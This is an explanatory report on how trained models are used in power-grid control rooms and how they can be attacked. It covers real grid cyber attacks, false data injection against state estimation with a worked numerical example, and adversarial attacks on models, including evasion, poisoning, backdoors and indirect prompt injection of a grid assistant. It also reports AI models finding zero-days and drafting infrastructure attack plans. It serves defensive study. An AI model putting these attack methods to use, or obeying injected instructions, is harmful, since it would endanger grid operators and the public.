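# Vulnerability of machine-learning models in power systems, and how attacks on them differ from conventional cyber attacks

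## How a power grid is run and where trained models are used

Power grid operators use software to forecast demand, estimate the state of the network from measurements, and decide how to respond. Engineers wrote most of that software as explicit equations and rules, but a growing part consists of trained models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from parameters that an algorithm has fitted to data. An attacker can make a trained model give wrong results by tampering with the data it reads or the data it was fitted to, even while every computer involved works as designed. A conventional cyber attack exploits faulty software, stolen credentials, weak communication protocols or hardware to gain access or issue commands. The harm that a model's wrong results could do depends on where the model is used in running the grid and on whether a person or another program acts on its output.

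### The control loop

A grid stores almost no energy in its wires, so generation has to match consumption from second to second. A mismatch makes the frequency drift away from 50 hertz in Europe or 60 in North America. The transmission system operator, which runs the high-voltage network, has to maintain this balance and keep every line and transformer within its limits. In Texas the operator is the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), whose *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) reports that about 1,250 generating units serve more than 27 million customers. An operator cannot send power down a chosen line, because power spreads over all the available paths. It can change how much each plant produces or which lines connect to each other.

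Instruments in substations measure voltages, currents and power flows and detect whether each circuit breaker is open or closed. A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system collects these readings every few seconds and also carries commands to breakers and power plants. The system needs its own communications network. RTE (2026), the French transmission operator, maintains one alongside its entire 63 to 400 kilovolt grid and calls it indispensable to the grid's security and control.

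The raw readings never agree exactly. Meters have errors, some fail to report, and several measure the same line from different ends. State estimation calculates the voltages and angles across the network that best fit all the readings (an angle is the timing of the alternating voltage at one point relative to another). These values determine the flow on every line. A related check, bad data detection, rejects measurements that do not fit the estimated state.

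The control room's programs use this picture to test whether the grid would survive the loss of any one element. This is the N-1 criterion; N-0 means the intact grid. The programs remove each line, transformer or generator in turn from a simulated copy of the network, recompute the flows and look for overloads. TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid and a large part of the German one, does this around the clock in the Netherlands. The calculations for one European security process had come to take longer than the interval between its results allowed, according to *Grid Security at Scale* (2026), a case study from LF Energy, the open-source foundation that hosts TenneT's new analysis engine.

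Running a grid also requires deciding how much each plant should generate. About a day ahead, a calculation called unit commitment determines which plants to start. Closer to delivery, optimal power flow finds the generator outputs that meet demand at the lowest cost while keeping flows and voltages within limits. Its security-constrained form also requires the limits to hold after any single outage. Forecasts are never exact, so the operator covers the remaining gap between supply and demand with control energy, which is output that plants and batteries can raise or lower at short notice.

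Switching is the cheaper way to relieve an overloaded line, because operators do not have to pay generators to change their planned output. Operators can redirect power onto other paths by opening a line, or by splitting a substation so that its lines connect to two separate busbars (the conductors on which lines meet) instead of one. Topology optimisation is the task of finding a good combination of these actions, which is difficult because the number of possible combinations multiplies with every substation included.

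Automatic protection acts without waiting for the control room. Relays at the ends of a line measure local currents and voltages, and when they detect a short circuit, they open the breakers within a fraction of a second. The sensors then measure the changed grid, and the loop starts again.

### What a trained model is

A trained model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes inputs, such as yesterday's demand and tomorrow's temperature, and computes an output, such as tomorrow's demand. To train it, engineers collect past inputs together with the right answers and define a loss, a number that grows as the model's outputs move away from those answers. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the loss over all the examples as small as it can. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe supervised training this way in *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches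 Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid*. The parameters usually stay fixed once the model is in use. A low loss on past examples is good evidence that the model will be accurate on similar inputs, but much weaker evidence that it will be accurate on different ones.

A predictor outputs a quantity. Dziho (2026) built one as a teaching example for *Artificial Intelligence*, a talk for the reliability body Texas RE, using Texas demand from 2023 and 2024. Its average error was 480 megawatts, against peaks of 70,000 to 85,000, although it had no weather data. A classifier outputs a label. Dziho's second example sorted the nodes of a 180-node distribution network into "normal" and "at risk of voltage trouble", and it was right in 84% of the test cases. That figure somewhat overstates how well it performed, because it missed five of the 21 nodes truly at risk, and in a control room a missed warning usually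 does more harm than a false alarm.

Some models substitute for a slow, exact solver. Engineers run the solver many thousands of times and train a model on the results. The model then approximates the solver's answer in a fraction of the time, but its output may violate the physical equations unless its designers add them as a constraint.

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error, without a list of right answers. It observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. Over many simulated episodes, the training algorithm shifts the agent towards actions that lead to more reward in the long run. For a grid, the reward might fall when lines overload and fall much further when the simulated network blacks out.

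### The main uses

| Use | What the model reads | What it outputs | Who or what acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load and renewable forecasts | Past demand or output, weather, calendar | Expected megawatts for each interval | Scheduling and security programs; operators |
| Stability assessment | Voltages, flows and generator outputs at one moment | "Secure" or "insecure", or a margin | An operator, who may order a full simulation or a preventive change |
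| State estimation | SCADA and other sensor measurements | Voltages and angles | Every later program in the loop |
| Power-flow substitutes | Demand, generation, network layout | Line flows or generator settings | A screening or dispatch program |
| Topology agents | Generation, demand, line flows, switch positions | A switching action | An operator; in research, the simulator itself |
| Anomaly detectors | Streams of measurements or market data | An alarm or a score | An analyst or operator |
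| Language-model assistants | Alarms, manuals, typed questions | Text, database queries, set-ups for simulations | An engineer or operator |

A model's place in the loop matters more here than its type. An error in a learned state estimate would pass into the N-1 check and the dispatch, whereas an error in an assistant's summary goes no further than the reader unless the reader acts on it.

### What is in service

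The energy industry has used artificial intelligence for decades, and only language models and other generative techniques are new, according to *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki, 2025), a talk by a director at the US National Laboratory of the Rockies. But documented use in control rooms is uneven, with forecasting well ahead of other applications.

ERCOT runs two trained forecasting tools, one for the charge held in batteries and one for large flexible loads (big consumers that can vary their demand). Each averages the results of seven models, uses a separate neural network for some extreme weather, and forecasts from two hours to a week ahead. The forecasts appear in an internal web tool that staff use to study market issues, so a person decides whether to act on them. Other forecasts go straight into another program. According to LF Energy, TenneT's new platform takes in operational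 forecasts, which may or may not come from trained models, and launches security analyses automatically, without anyone having to approve each figure.

Dziho also lists three real operational uses: inspecting lines with drones and image recognition, monitoring vegetation from satellite images, and dynamic line rating, which adjusts a line's permitted load to current conditions. Line inspection and vegetation monitoring serve maintenance, while dynamic line rating changes the limits operators use to judge whether a line is overloaded.

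The clearest case of action without prior approval comes from Switzerland. Swissgrid (2026) uses a tool named the Optimizer to estimate how much control energy the grid will soon need, select the cheapest offers and activate them fully automatically. The tool began as decision support, but control-room staff were sceptical and hardly used it, so Swissgrid brought in interns to raise the usage rate. Between January and May 2025, the company turned it into an autopilot in live operation. Operators now check the results regularly instead of approving each activation. Swissgrid calls the Optimizer artificial intelligence but does not name the method. It probably uses a trained model, since such models are well suited to estimating imbalances in advance, but this is an inference.

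The same caution applies even more strongly to topology optimisation. TenneT's GridOptions tool recommends switching plans for a part of the Dutch 110 kilovolt grid with nine controllable substations. Its first version, described in detail in *GridOptions Tool* by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, contains no trained model, although *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* counts the tool among the first AI-based decision tools in transmission control rooms. The first version computes approximate flows for every permitted arrangement, discards arrangements that overload lines, and uses a shortest-path algorithm to find the best sequence through the day. Relatively simple plans often cut the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20%. Machine learning appears only among the planned ways to speed the tool up. In April 2026 an LF Energy case study listed "ML-driven topology optimisation" among TenneT's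 measures against congestion. A trained component may therefore have been added since, but the case study does not describe one or identify who acts on its output.

NESO, the system operator in Great Britain, found topology optimisation partly developed and operational at 13 transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the United States, but judged the technology to be at an early stage. Most of these tools could work by search or integer programming, so the count does not show how many operators use trained models. Idaho National Laboratory's *Transmission Topology Optimization* describes a tool that reads the existing state estimate and recommends switching sequences to operators. It reports that topology optimisation has long been studied but has had limited operational use in the United States.

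On the public evidence, reinforcement-learning agents for this task are still only in simulation, and none of the operators' documents discussed here records one in service. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) describes how such an agent might be used in a control room. A dispatcher reviews the network every five minutes and receives a recommended action with its predicted effect and a confidence level. The dispatcher can then accept it, ask for an explanation, or use conventional tools to look for a better action. The paper tests its agent in Grid2Op, a simulated grid built for this kind of research.

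Stability assessment has a longer history of trials on real networks. Zhang and colleagues cite a European project, iTesla, that built a security-assessment toolbox around decision trees, and a validation of the same approach on the Entergy system in New Orleans. Neither shows that the approach is in routine use today. There is even less evidence of learned state estimation on real networks. Zhang and colleagues cite a neural network with built-in physics that performs the task in research, but ERCOT does not list such a model among its current uses.

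Learned substitutes for solvers attract interest because exact calculation is slow. ERCOT has to limit the scope of its real-time security-constrained studies for this reason and lists a learned accelerator as a potential use. *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026), from EPRI, the US industry's research institute, presents an open competition for learned unit commitment using data from the Irish grid, which suggests that it is still unclear which techniques work. The boldest claim comes from a manager at Argonne National Laboratory, who said, as MeriTalk reported, that a model from several national laboratories had run grid computations 4,000 times faster than most utilities can, in demonstration projects. The figure is hard to use without a named baseline or an error rate. Conventional software can also be made faster. TenneT's tenfold speedup came from running many copies of a conventional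 simulation engine in parallel.

Anomaly detection is somewhere between trial and regular use. In one review, ERCOT describes a detector for faulty market prices as already deployed in one passage and as under development in another. It seems more likely that the detector is still under development, because ERCOT also describes a rule-based check as the current method. That check has left some errors unnoticed for more than six months.

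Language-model assistants are mostly at the prototype stage. EPRI offers a public demonstration of aLLarMa, which answers plain-English questions about alarms and network data and has begun to suggest basic actions. EPRI keeps the operational data separate from the language model and claims that this design eliminates invented answers, though its presentation reports no test of this. A second EPRI prototype, Raphson, directs several software agents that configure and run grid studies after an engineer approves the scope of work. NREL, a US national laboratory, has proposed a language model for grid operation called eGridGPT. A new test bed at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is meant to let operators try such tools without real-world consequences. Its advisor Bruce Walker told AZoM that the team hopes utilities will gain confidence in using AI in the control room.

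It is less clear how far the French operator, RTE, uses trained models. *AI for power grid development studies* (Lefieux, 2023) presented five applications at RTE as challenges, research experiments or IT developments. More recently, RTE's *Assistant Intelligent pour les études d’exploitation électrique* advertised an internship on an assistant for operating studies, which suggests that the project is still being studied. The engine that RTE is known to use across its grid operations, and that TenneT has adopted, is conventional simulation software. This evidence does not rule out that RTE uses trained forecasts in its daily work.

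Where human approval exists, it varies considerably in which errors it can catch. GridOptions recalculates each plan with the same simulator that TenneT uses in its ordinary processes, and operators see the N-0 and N-1 flows before they choose. This helps them catch bad recommendations, and would still do so if a trained model generated the plans. But it does little to reveal errors in the forecasts or the description of the grid, because the recommendation and the recalculation both use them as inputs.

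## Conventional cyber attacks and false data injection

In a conventional cyber attack, the easiest way into a power company's computers and devices is often with a valid username and password. An attacker can trick an employee into revealing them, steal them from an infected computer, or look up a factory default password that the buyer never changed. The attacker can then log in as an authorised user without any program malfunctioning.

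Attackers can also exploit flaws in software. For example, a program with a mistake in its code may run an attacker's instructions when it receives a malformed message. Once someone finds the mistake, the manufacturer can correct it with a patch, an updated version of the program. A flaw that the manufacturer does not yet know about is called a zero-day.

Weak protocols are a separate problem, because they can let an attacker in even when they work as designed. Many of the protocols that carry commands to substations date from when only the utility could reach the network, and they don't verify who sent a command. Anyone who gets onto such a network can operate equipment by sending correctly formatted messages. In *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing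 centre, warned that attackers might inject commands directly if companies restricted what each operator's workstation could do. They recommended authenticating the protocol or the communication path. US-CERT's *CrashOverride Malware* (2017) relayed two security firms' findings about a platform for attacking industrial control systems, reportedly used in Ukraine in 2016.

Attackers can also get in through suppliers and contractors, who often have remote access to the equipment they installed. They usually connect through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection into a company's internal network. An attacker who breaks into a supplier's systems gains the same access. Some installers also use the same passwords for many customers, so one stolen password may give access to dozens of sites.

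### The Ukrainian blackout of 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three regional distribution companies in Ukraine. Experts widely describe this as the first known power outage caused by a cyber attack (Insurance Journal, 2016). The US government later attributed the attack to Russian state actors.

CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, the official account, is based mostly on interviews that a team from several US agencies held with staff at six Ukrainian organisations. The team could not independently review the technical evidence. The SANS analysts saw malware samples and some technical data, and their reconstruction agrees with the interviews on the main points.

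The attackers seem to have got in more than six months earlier. They emailed office staff Microsoft Office documents that prompted them to enable macros, which are small programs inside a document. Anyone who agreed installed the malware. SANS and E-ISAC observed no exploit code (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) at any stage. The attackers then stole passwords and used the companies' own VPNs to cross from the office network into the control network. Those VPNs apparently did not require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a token.

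On the day of the attack, they took over the operators' workstations, locked the operators out and opened the breakers from the operators' own control screens. At one company, Kyivoblenergo, they disconnected 30 substations for three hours. The total number of substations disconnected is uncertain. SANS and E-ISAC give "at least 27" for all three companies, fewer than the figure for Kyivoblenergo alone, and they consider this total too low.

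The attackers also tried to slow the recovery. They overwrote the built-in software of the converters that pass commands to the substations, so operators could not have closed the breakers remotely even from a clean workstation. They erased files on other computers, scheduled backup power supplies to switch off, and flooded a call centre with thousands of calls. The attackers caused the outage themselves by operating the breakers through the companies' own software. According to SANS and E-ISAC, the malware only provided access and delayed repairs, although early press coverage blamed it for the blackout.

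The companies restored power within hours by disconnecting infected machines and switching to manual operation. Opening a breaker does not damage it, so staff could close the breakers again without the control system. Repairing the computers took longer, and all three companies were still working under constraints when the US team published its account two months later. SANS and E-ISAC rate the effect on the national power system as low because the outage was short and reached a small share of Ukrainian consumers.

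### The attack on Polish energy plants in 2025

Ten years later, on 29 December 2025, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a combined heat and power plant serving almost half a million customers, and a manufacturing company. The *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published on 30 January 2026 by Poland's national computer emergency response team, CERT Polska, describes the attacks as purely destructive, with no ransom demand.

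Each farm connects to the distribution network through an unmanned substation, where a device served as both firewall and VPN gateway. The device was reachable from the internet and accepted a password without a second factor. CERT Polska could not establish exactly how the attackers got past it, because the attackers reset every such device and destroyed the logs. Some of the devices had previously contained known software flaws, in some cases for long periods. The attackers may also have exploited reused passwords, which are common in the industry.

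The attackers relied on default passwords for much of the rest of the attack, using them to log into the remote terminal units. These controllers send a substation's readings to the distribution operator and carry out its commands. The attackers loaded corrupted software onto some units, which then restarted endlessly, and deleted the files on others. In two cases they also disabled protection relays. The manufacturer of the most common terminal unit offered a way to check that new software was authentic, but owners had to switch it on, and none had.

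The distribution operators could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely, but the farms kept generating. CERT Polska says the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation too. According to the analyses it cites, even losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish system at the time. At the large heat and power plant, security software stopped the data-erasing program after it had started on more than 100 machines.

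The attack had a larger physical effect at a second, smaller plant, which supplies heat to about 50,000 people. This became public only in August 2026, with CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. The attackers went from a compromised wind farm into a private mobile network that a distribution operator used to communicate with remote sites. The network was configured to let any device contact any other, including a controller at the plant that still had its default password. From there, the attackers switched several industrial controllers to a stopped state and locked them with a new password. A steam turbine and the plant's water treatment shut down.

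Maintenance work was under way that day, so plant staff first blamed a contractor's mistake. They reset the controllers to factory settings and reloaded their programs from backups while the attackers were still in the network. Customers lost neither heat nor electricity. The reset shortened the outage, but it also erased the controllers' logs, which is one reason the investigation took more than three months. CERT Polska does not describe how the wind and solar farms repaired their own equipment. SecurityWeek reported that the attack permanently damaged some control devices.

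Neither investigation mentions a trained model as a target or establishes that the attackers needed an unknown software flaw. Stolen or unchanged passwords and poorly separated networks explain most of what happened. In both countries, the attackers mostly used the equipment's built-in functions, such as opening a breaker or accepting new software. Repairs were also similar, since engineers could disconnect the affected machines, restore them to a known good state and run the equipment by hand in the meantime.

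### AI-assisted discovery of software flaws in 2026

Finding an unknown flaw used to require scarce expertise, which made it one of the harder ways to break into a grid. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of these flaws, known as zero-days, including some in every major operating system. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system widely used in firewalls. The trade magazine POWER argued that the same ability would very likely expose flaws in ageing utility control systems. The model can also analyse compiled programs without their source code. IBM's *Anthropic's most powerful AI raises the stakes for cybersecurity* points out that this brings decades-old equipment within reach even when the source code has been lost.

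*Security Update* (Gluck, 2026), a briefing for members of the US grid operator PJM, listed among the month's important alerts a new private model that helps find vulnerabilities faster. In September, OpenAI rated its Astra model "Critical" under its own risk framework. According to *OpenAI's Astra Crosses 'Critical' Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* (Kovacs, 2026), this level applies to a model that can independently find and exploit zero-days across many well-defended systems.

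Defenders also have these tools. Infobae's *Eléctricas de Estados Unidos usan la IA Mythos de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Duke Energy and other US utilities gained access to Anthropic's models in late summer and are using them to search for flaws. It also repeats a claim, attributed to Anthropic, that the company's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. That figure covers software of all kinds and reached Infobae through a security vendor, so it is weak evidence about the grid.

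The balance between attackers and defenders probably depends more on patching flaws than on finding them. A utility often needs a planned outage, the vendor's cooperation and sometimes a regulator's approval to update a substation's software, and POWER estimates the delay at months or years. An official of the American Public Power Association told S&P Global that patches would have to come as quickly as the models find flaws. Until they do, finding flaws faster helps attackers more against substations than against office computers, which are updated routinely.

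Evidence that AI can plan a whole attack on a grid is weaker. The security firm Frenos tested ten models, and the three best produced workable plans against water and power systems in about 90% of attempts, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. The best open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, did so in 36%. But Frenos gave the models information about their targets and ran the tests in simulation. Some plans left out critical steps or assumed access that the attacker would not have had. AI had already played a small part in Poland, where CERT Polska believes that a language model wrote most of the data-erasing script used against the manufacturing company. The script's method of overwriting files looked faster than the obvious one but was much slower.

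In all these examples, attackers or defenders use AI as a tool. The weaknesses it finds are still in ordinary software, and a patch can remove them.

### State estimation and the residual test

The attackers in Ukraine and Poland sent commands or destroyed equipment, and staff noticed within minutes or hours that something was wrong. An attacker who can alter measurements could instead leave every machine running and give the control room a false picture of the grid. Operators use bad data detection to find faulty readings, and the mathematics of this method determines which false readings it can catch.

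State estimation starts from a model of how the measurements depend on the state of the grid:

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m readings, x is the list of n unknown state values, and e is the list of measurement errors. The matrix H converts any state into the readings that perfect meters would show. In the DC model, a common linear approximation, the state consists of voltage angles. The power flow on a line is the difference between the angles at its two ends, divided by the line's reactance, a measure of how strongly the line opposes alternating current. H therefore depends on the layout of the network and the reactances of its lines.

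A grid has more meters than unknowns. The least-squares estimate, written x̂, is the state that makes the sum of the squared mismatches with the readings as small as possible. For equally accurate meters it is

x̂ = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀz

In practice, operators give more weight to the more accurate meters, which changes the formula but not the argument that follows.

The mismatch that remains is the residual, r = z − Hx̂. Bad data detection raises an alarm when the residual's norm, ‖r‖, exceeds a threshold. If the measurement errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, then ‖r‖²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom. Engineers can then set the threshold so that readings without bad data cause a false alarm in, say, 5% of cases.

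In a simple example, three lines of reactance 1 connect substations A, B and C in a triangle. The angle at A is zero by convention, so the state consists of the angles at B and C. The meters record the flow from B to A, from C to A and from B to C, so H has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). If the readings are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, the estimate is (0.10, 0.05), and the residual is zero because the third reading equals the first minus the second.

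There are three readings and two unknowns here, so the test only checks whether the third reading equals the first minus the second. The norm of the residual is the size of any discrepancy, divided by √3.

### False data injection

Liu, Ning and Reiter showed in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2009) how an attacker can pass this test. The attacker adds a list of false amounts, a, to the true readings and chooses it to have the form

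a = Hc

where c is any change in the state that the attacker wants the operator to believe in. The estimator receives z + Hc and returns x̂ + c. The new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂ = r

which is exactly the old one. If the original readings passed the test, the false ones pass too, however large c is. Together they are the readings that the meters would have sent if the grid really had been in the other state.

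In the three-substation network, an attacker who wants to raise the estimated angle at B by 0.02 chooses c = (0.02, 0), which gives a = (0.02, 0, 0.02). Tampering with only the first meter gives a different result.

| Added to the readings | Readings received | Estimated state | Norm of the residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0.10, 0.05, 0.05) | (0.10, 0.05) | 0 |
| (0.02, 0, 0.02) | (0.12, 0.05, 0.07) | (0.12, 0.05) | 0 |
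| (0.02, 0, 0) | (0.12, 0.05, 0.05) | (0.113, 0.057) | about 0.0115 |

The coordinated change moves the estimate by exactly 0.02 and does not change the residual. The change to one meter violates the equation relating the three readings. Whether it sets off an alarm depends on how accurate the meters normally are. With a standard deviation of 0.005, ‖r‖²/σ² is about 5.3, which exceeds the 5% threshold of 3.84. With a standard deviation of 0.01, it is only 1.3, and the operator would take the discrepancy for ordinary noise. Even when the alarm sounds, the operator cannot tell from the residual which meter is wrong, because with so few meters the residual has the same size at all three.

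The actual flows do not change, but the estimate overstates the flow from B to A by 20% and the flow from B to C by 40%. An operator who relies on it might pay to relieve a line that has spare capacity. If the estimate understated the flows instead, the operator might miss a real overload.

False data injection works even when all the software runs as designed. The least-squares formula returns the correct answer for the readings it receives, but the residual test can only check whether those readings agree with one another, not whether they are true. A manufacturer cannot patch this weakness as it would patch a coding error. The attack does not exploit a trained model either, because engineers derived H from the physics of the network. Attacks on grid software therefore do not all fall into those that exploit a software flaw and those that exploit a trained model. An adversarial example,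 which is an input altered on purpose so that a trained model gives a wrong output, also needs no software flaw. The absence of such a flaw therefore does not by itself distinguish attacks on trained models from other attacks.

### What the attacker needs

False data injection usually depends on a conventional attack for access, because the attacker has to change the readings at the meters, in the terminal units, on the communication links or in the control centre. The attackers in Poland gained control of terminal units at many farms and wrecked them. An attacker with the same control might have kept the units running and sent false values, although neither the Polish nor the Ukrainian investigators reported this.

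In the three-substation network, no change to a single meter can have the form Hc, but a suitable change to any two can. An attacker who controls k meters can always find a hidden attack if k is at least m − n + 1, whichever meters they are. The other m − k meters then impose fewer than n conditions on the n values in c, so a nonzero solution always exists. A well-chosen smaller set may also be enough, because shifting the angle at one substation affects only the flows on its own lines and the power balance there and at its neighbours. However, no hidden attack exists if the meters that the attacker cannot touch are enough to determine the whole state, so an operator can prevent these attacks by securing a carefully selected subset of the meters.

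The attacker also has to know H, which changes whenever an operator switches a line or splits a substation. An attacker who uses an outdated network diagram produces slightly inconsistent readings, and the resulting residual grows with the size of the shift. Keeping the network secret gives only limited protection, because genuine readings always come close to satisfying the network's equations. Someone who has recorded enough of them under varied conditions can work out approximately which combinations are consistent.

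The linear model is a simplification. Control centres generally estimate the state with the full AC equations, z = h(x) + e, in which h is nonlinear and the readings include voltages and reactive power (the part of the power that oscillates between source and load without doing useful work). An attack of the form a = h(x̂ + c) − h(x̂) is still perfectly hidden in this model, but the false amounts depend on the current state of the grid, so the attacker needs up-to-date estimates for the affected area as well as the network data. An attacker who uses the linear formula leaves a residual that may disappear in the noise when the shift is small but grows with larger shifts. The test can therefore limit how far such an attacker moves the estimate without being noticed.

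## How a trained model can be attacked

AI can be the target of an attack as well as the tool. An attacker may want a grid operator's trained model to give wrong results, run too slowly or reveal information. AI can play both roles in the same attack, because an attacker can train one model to produce inputs that mislead another.

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on trained models. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current taxonomy of these attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The taxonomy covers attacks that exploit the way a model learns from data. It excludes mistakes that a model makes without anyone tampering with it, and it excludes attacks on the computers and networks that run the model because those belong to ordinary cybersecurity.

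### The main types of attack

| Attack | When it happens | What the attacker does | Possible effect in a grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | In use | Changes an input slightly so that the output is wrong | A stability model labels an insecure state "secure" |
| Data poisoning | In training | Adds false training examples or alters real ones | A load forecast is too low every evening |
| Backdoor | In training and in use | Plants a trigger in the training data and later adds it to a live input | A fault detector reports "no fault" whenever the trigger is present |
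| Model poisoning | In training or delivery | Changes the model's parameters | A supplier delivers a model with hidden behaviour |
| Model extraction | In use | Sends many inputs and builds a copy from the outputs | The attacker can prepare an evasion attack on the copy |
| Attacks on data privacy | In use | Infers facts about the training data from the outputs | The attacker learns about a customer's electricity use |
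| Energy-latency attack | In use | Sends inputs that take unusually long to process | A result arrives too late for the operator to use |

The grid effects in the table are illustrations, and researchers have tested some of these attacks on power data far more than others. Zhang and colleagues concentrated their review on evasion and poisoning and left privacy attacks to future research.

NIST's taxonomy sorts the attacks by goal. Availability attacks make the model useless to its users, and integrity attacks make it produce the errors the attacker wants. Privacy attacks, which include model extraction, obtain information about the training data or the model. Poisoning can serve more than one goal. An attacker can use it to degrade a model on all inputs, which engineers will probably notice when they test its accuracy, or to make the model fail on a few selected inputs, which an accuracy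 test may miss.

Because the NIST taxonomy sorts attacks by goal, the same technique can appear in several places. Model poisoning, for example, has three separate identifiers, as Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) point out in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute. They sort attacks by technique instead and arrive at eleven types. One type that NIST does not list is malicious code inside a model file. The code runs when someone opens the file, regardless of what the model has learned, so this attack is closer to the infected documents that the attackers sent to Ukrainian office staff.

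Language models have a further weakness because they receive both instructions and data as text. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a document or message that the model will later process. A control-room assistant that summarises maintenance reports could treat a sentence in one of them as a command. Forecasting and stability models take numbers as inputs, so an attacker has to manipulate those numbers instead.

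### The evasion problem

Training adjusts a model's parameters to make its loss small. An attacker who wants to evade the model leaves the parameters alone and changes the input to make the loss large. Chen, Tan and Deka (2018), in *Is Machine Learning in Power Systems Vulnerable?*, point out this symmetry. If x is the true input, y the right answer, f the model with parameters θ, and L the loss, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves

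maximise L(f(x + δ; θ), y) over δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every input i

The limit ε is meant to keep the change from being noticed. Without it, the attacker could replace the input with a completely different one, and a wrong output would be little evidence that the model is vulnerable. Other versions limit how many input values the attacker may change, which suits an attacker who controls only a few sensors.

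Finding the best δ exactly is usually too hard for a neural network, but calculus gives a good approximation. The gradient of the loss is the list of numbers g₁, g₂, … that state how fast the loss rises as each input rises. For small changes,

L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ≈ L(f(x; θ), y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …

Every term in the sum is as large as possible when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and the full size ε. The attacker therefore chooses

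δ = ε · sign(g)

This is the fast gradient sign method, which needs only one gradient calculation. The approximation becomes less accurate as ε grows, so stronger attacks take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one. If a step takes the input outside the limit, the attack moves it back to the edge.

A linear model shows why small changes can have a large effect. Suppose a model has 100 inputs, each with a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1, and calculates its score by multiplying each input by its weight and adding up the results. The attacker raises every input with a positive weight by 0.02 and lowers every input with a negative weight by 0.02. Each change adds 0.002 to the score, and together they add

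100 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.2

If the model labels a state "insecure" whenever the score is below zero, a state whose score rises from −0.15 to 0.05 passes as secure. With 1,000 inputs and weights of the same size, the score would move by 2. Many neural networks, though nonlinear, behave almost linearly over a small range, with the gradient taking the place of the weights.

Real attackers do not always use gradients. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing web pages, in which researchers examined 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made with simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring images. A gradient attack is still a useful test because it comes closer to the worst that a capable attacker could do.

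### Noise, unfamiliar conditions and ordinary error

An adversarial example differs from a noisy measurement more in direction than in size. Suppose that meter errors also change each of the 100 inputs by 0.02, but up or down at random. Most of the effects on the score cancel out, and the standard deviation of the total is only 0.02, a tenth of the 0.2 change the attacker causes. Noise could match the attack only if all 100 errors had the right sign, which has a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. A model can therefore be very stable when engineers test it with random noise and still be easy for an attacker to mislead.

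A load forecast can also become unreliable without an attack, for example during a heatwave hotter than any in the training data or after a new data centre changes the pattern of demand. The inputs in these cases are accurate but usually far from the training examples, whereas an adversarial example can be very close to an input that the model handles correctly. Collecting more data helps with heatwaves but may do little about adversarial examples, because the attacker can look for the errors that remain.

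Models also make mistakes on familiar, unaltered data. Dziho's voltage classifier, for example, missed some of the nodes at risk. An operator who sees a wrong output cannot tell from the output alone whether noise, unfamiliar conditions, ordinary error or an attacker caused it. To find out, someone would have to compare the input the model received with what the meters measured. An attacker who can erase logs, as the attackers in Poland did, could make that comparison impossible.

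### What the attacker needs to know

An attacker needs the model's parameters to calculate a gradient. NIST calls an attack with full knowledge of the model white-box. Full knowledge is a very strong assumption, and researchers use it mainly to test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the model works but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box attacks lie in between, for example when the attacker has data similar to the training data.

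Black-box attackers can estimate a model's gradient by changing an input slightly and observing how the output changes. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to mislead a classifier. An attacker can easily send that many to a commercial service open to any paying customer. Outsiders normally can't query a model in a control room directly, so an attacker would have to send hundreds of altered inputs through the measurement system and find a way to see the results. Either step could expose the attacker.

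An attacker can avoid most of these queries by training a substitute model on similar data, calculating adversarial examples for it, and using them against the real model. This is known as a transfer attack, and it often works because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar patterns. In the linear example, suppose that the substitute has the right sign for 80 of the 100 weights. The 80 correct changes add 0.16 to the real score and the 20 wrong ones subtract 0.04, so the score still rises by 0.12. Keeping the real parameters secret therefore reduces the effect by 40% in this case, from 0.20 to 0.12.

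Some attacks use the real model's outputs. In *GAN-GRID*, Efatinasab, Azadi and colleagues (2024) attacked models that predict whether a grid is stable. They trained a second network to turn random numbers into grid-like data, using only the predictor's output as feedback. On a simulated dataset, the predictors were up to 99.9% accurate before the attack, but they classified up to 99% of the generated data as stable. Efatinasab and colleagues call the attacker's access grey-box, although in NIST's terms an attacker who sees only the outputs is closer to black-box.

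The 99% figure probably overstates the danger to a real control room. The attacker needs a long series of answers from the predictor. The feedback rewards invented data only for being accepted by the predictor, so the data may not agree with the grid's other measurements. An operator who sees it next to ordinary readings might notice the mismatch even if the predictor raises no alarm.

### An early demonstration on power data

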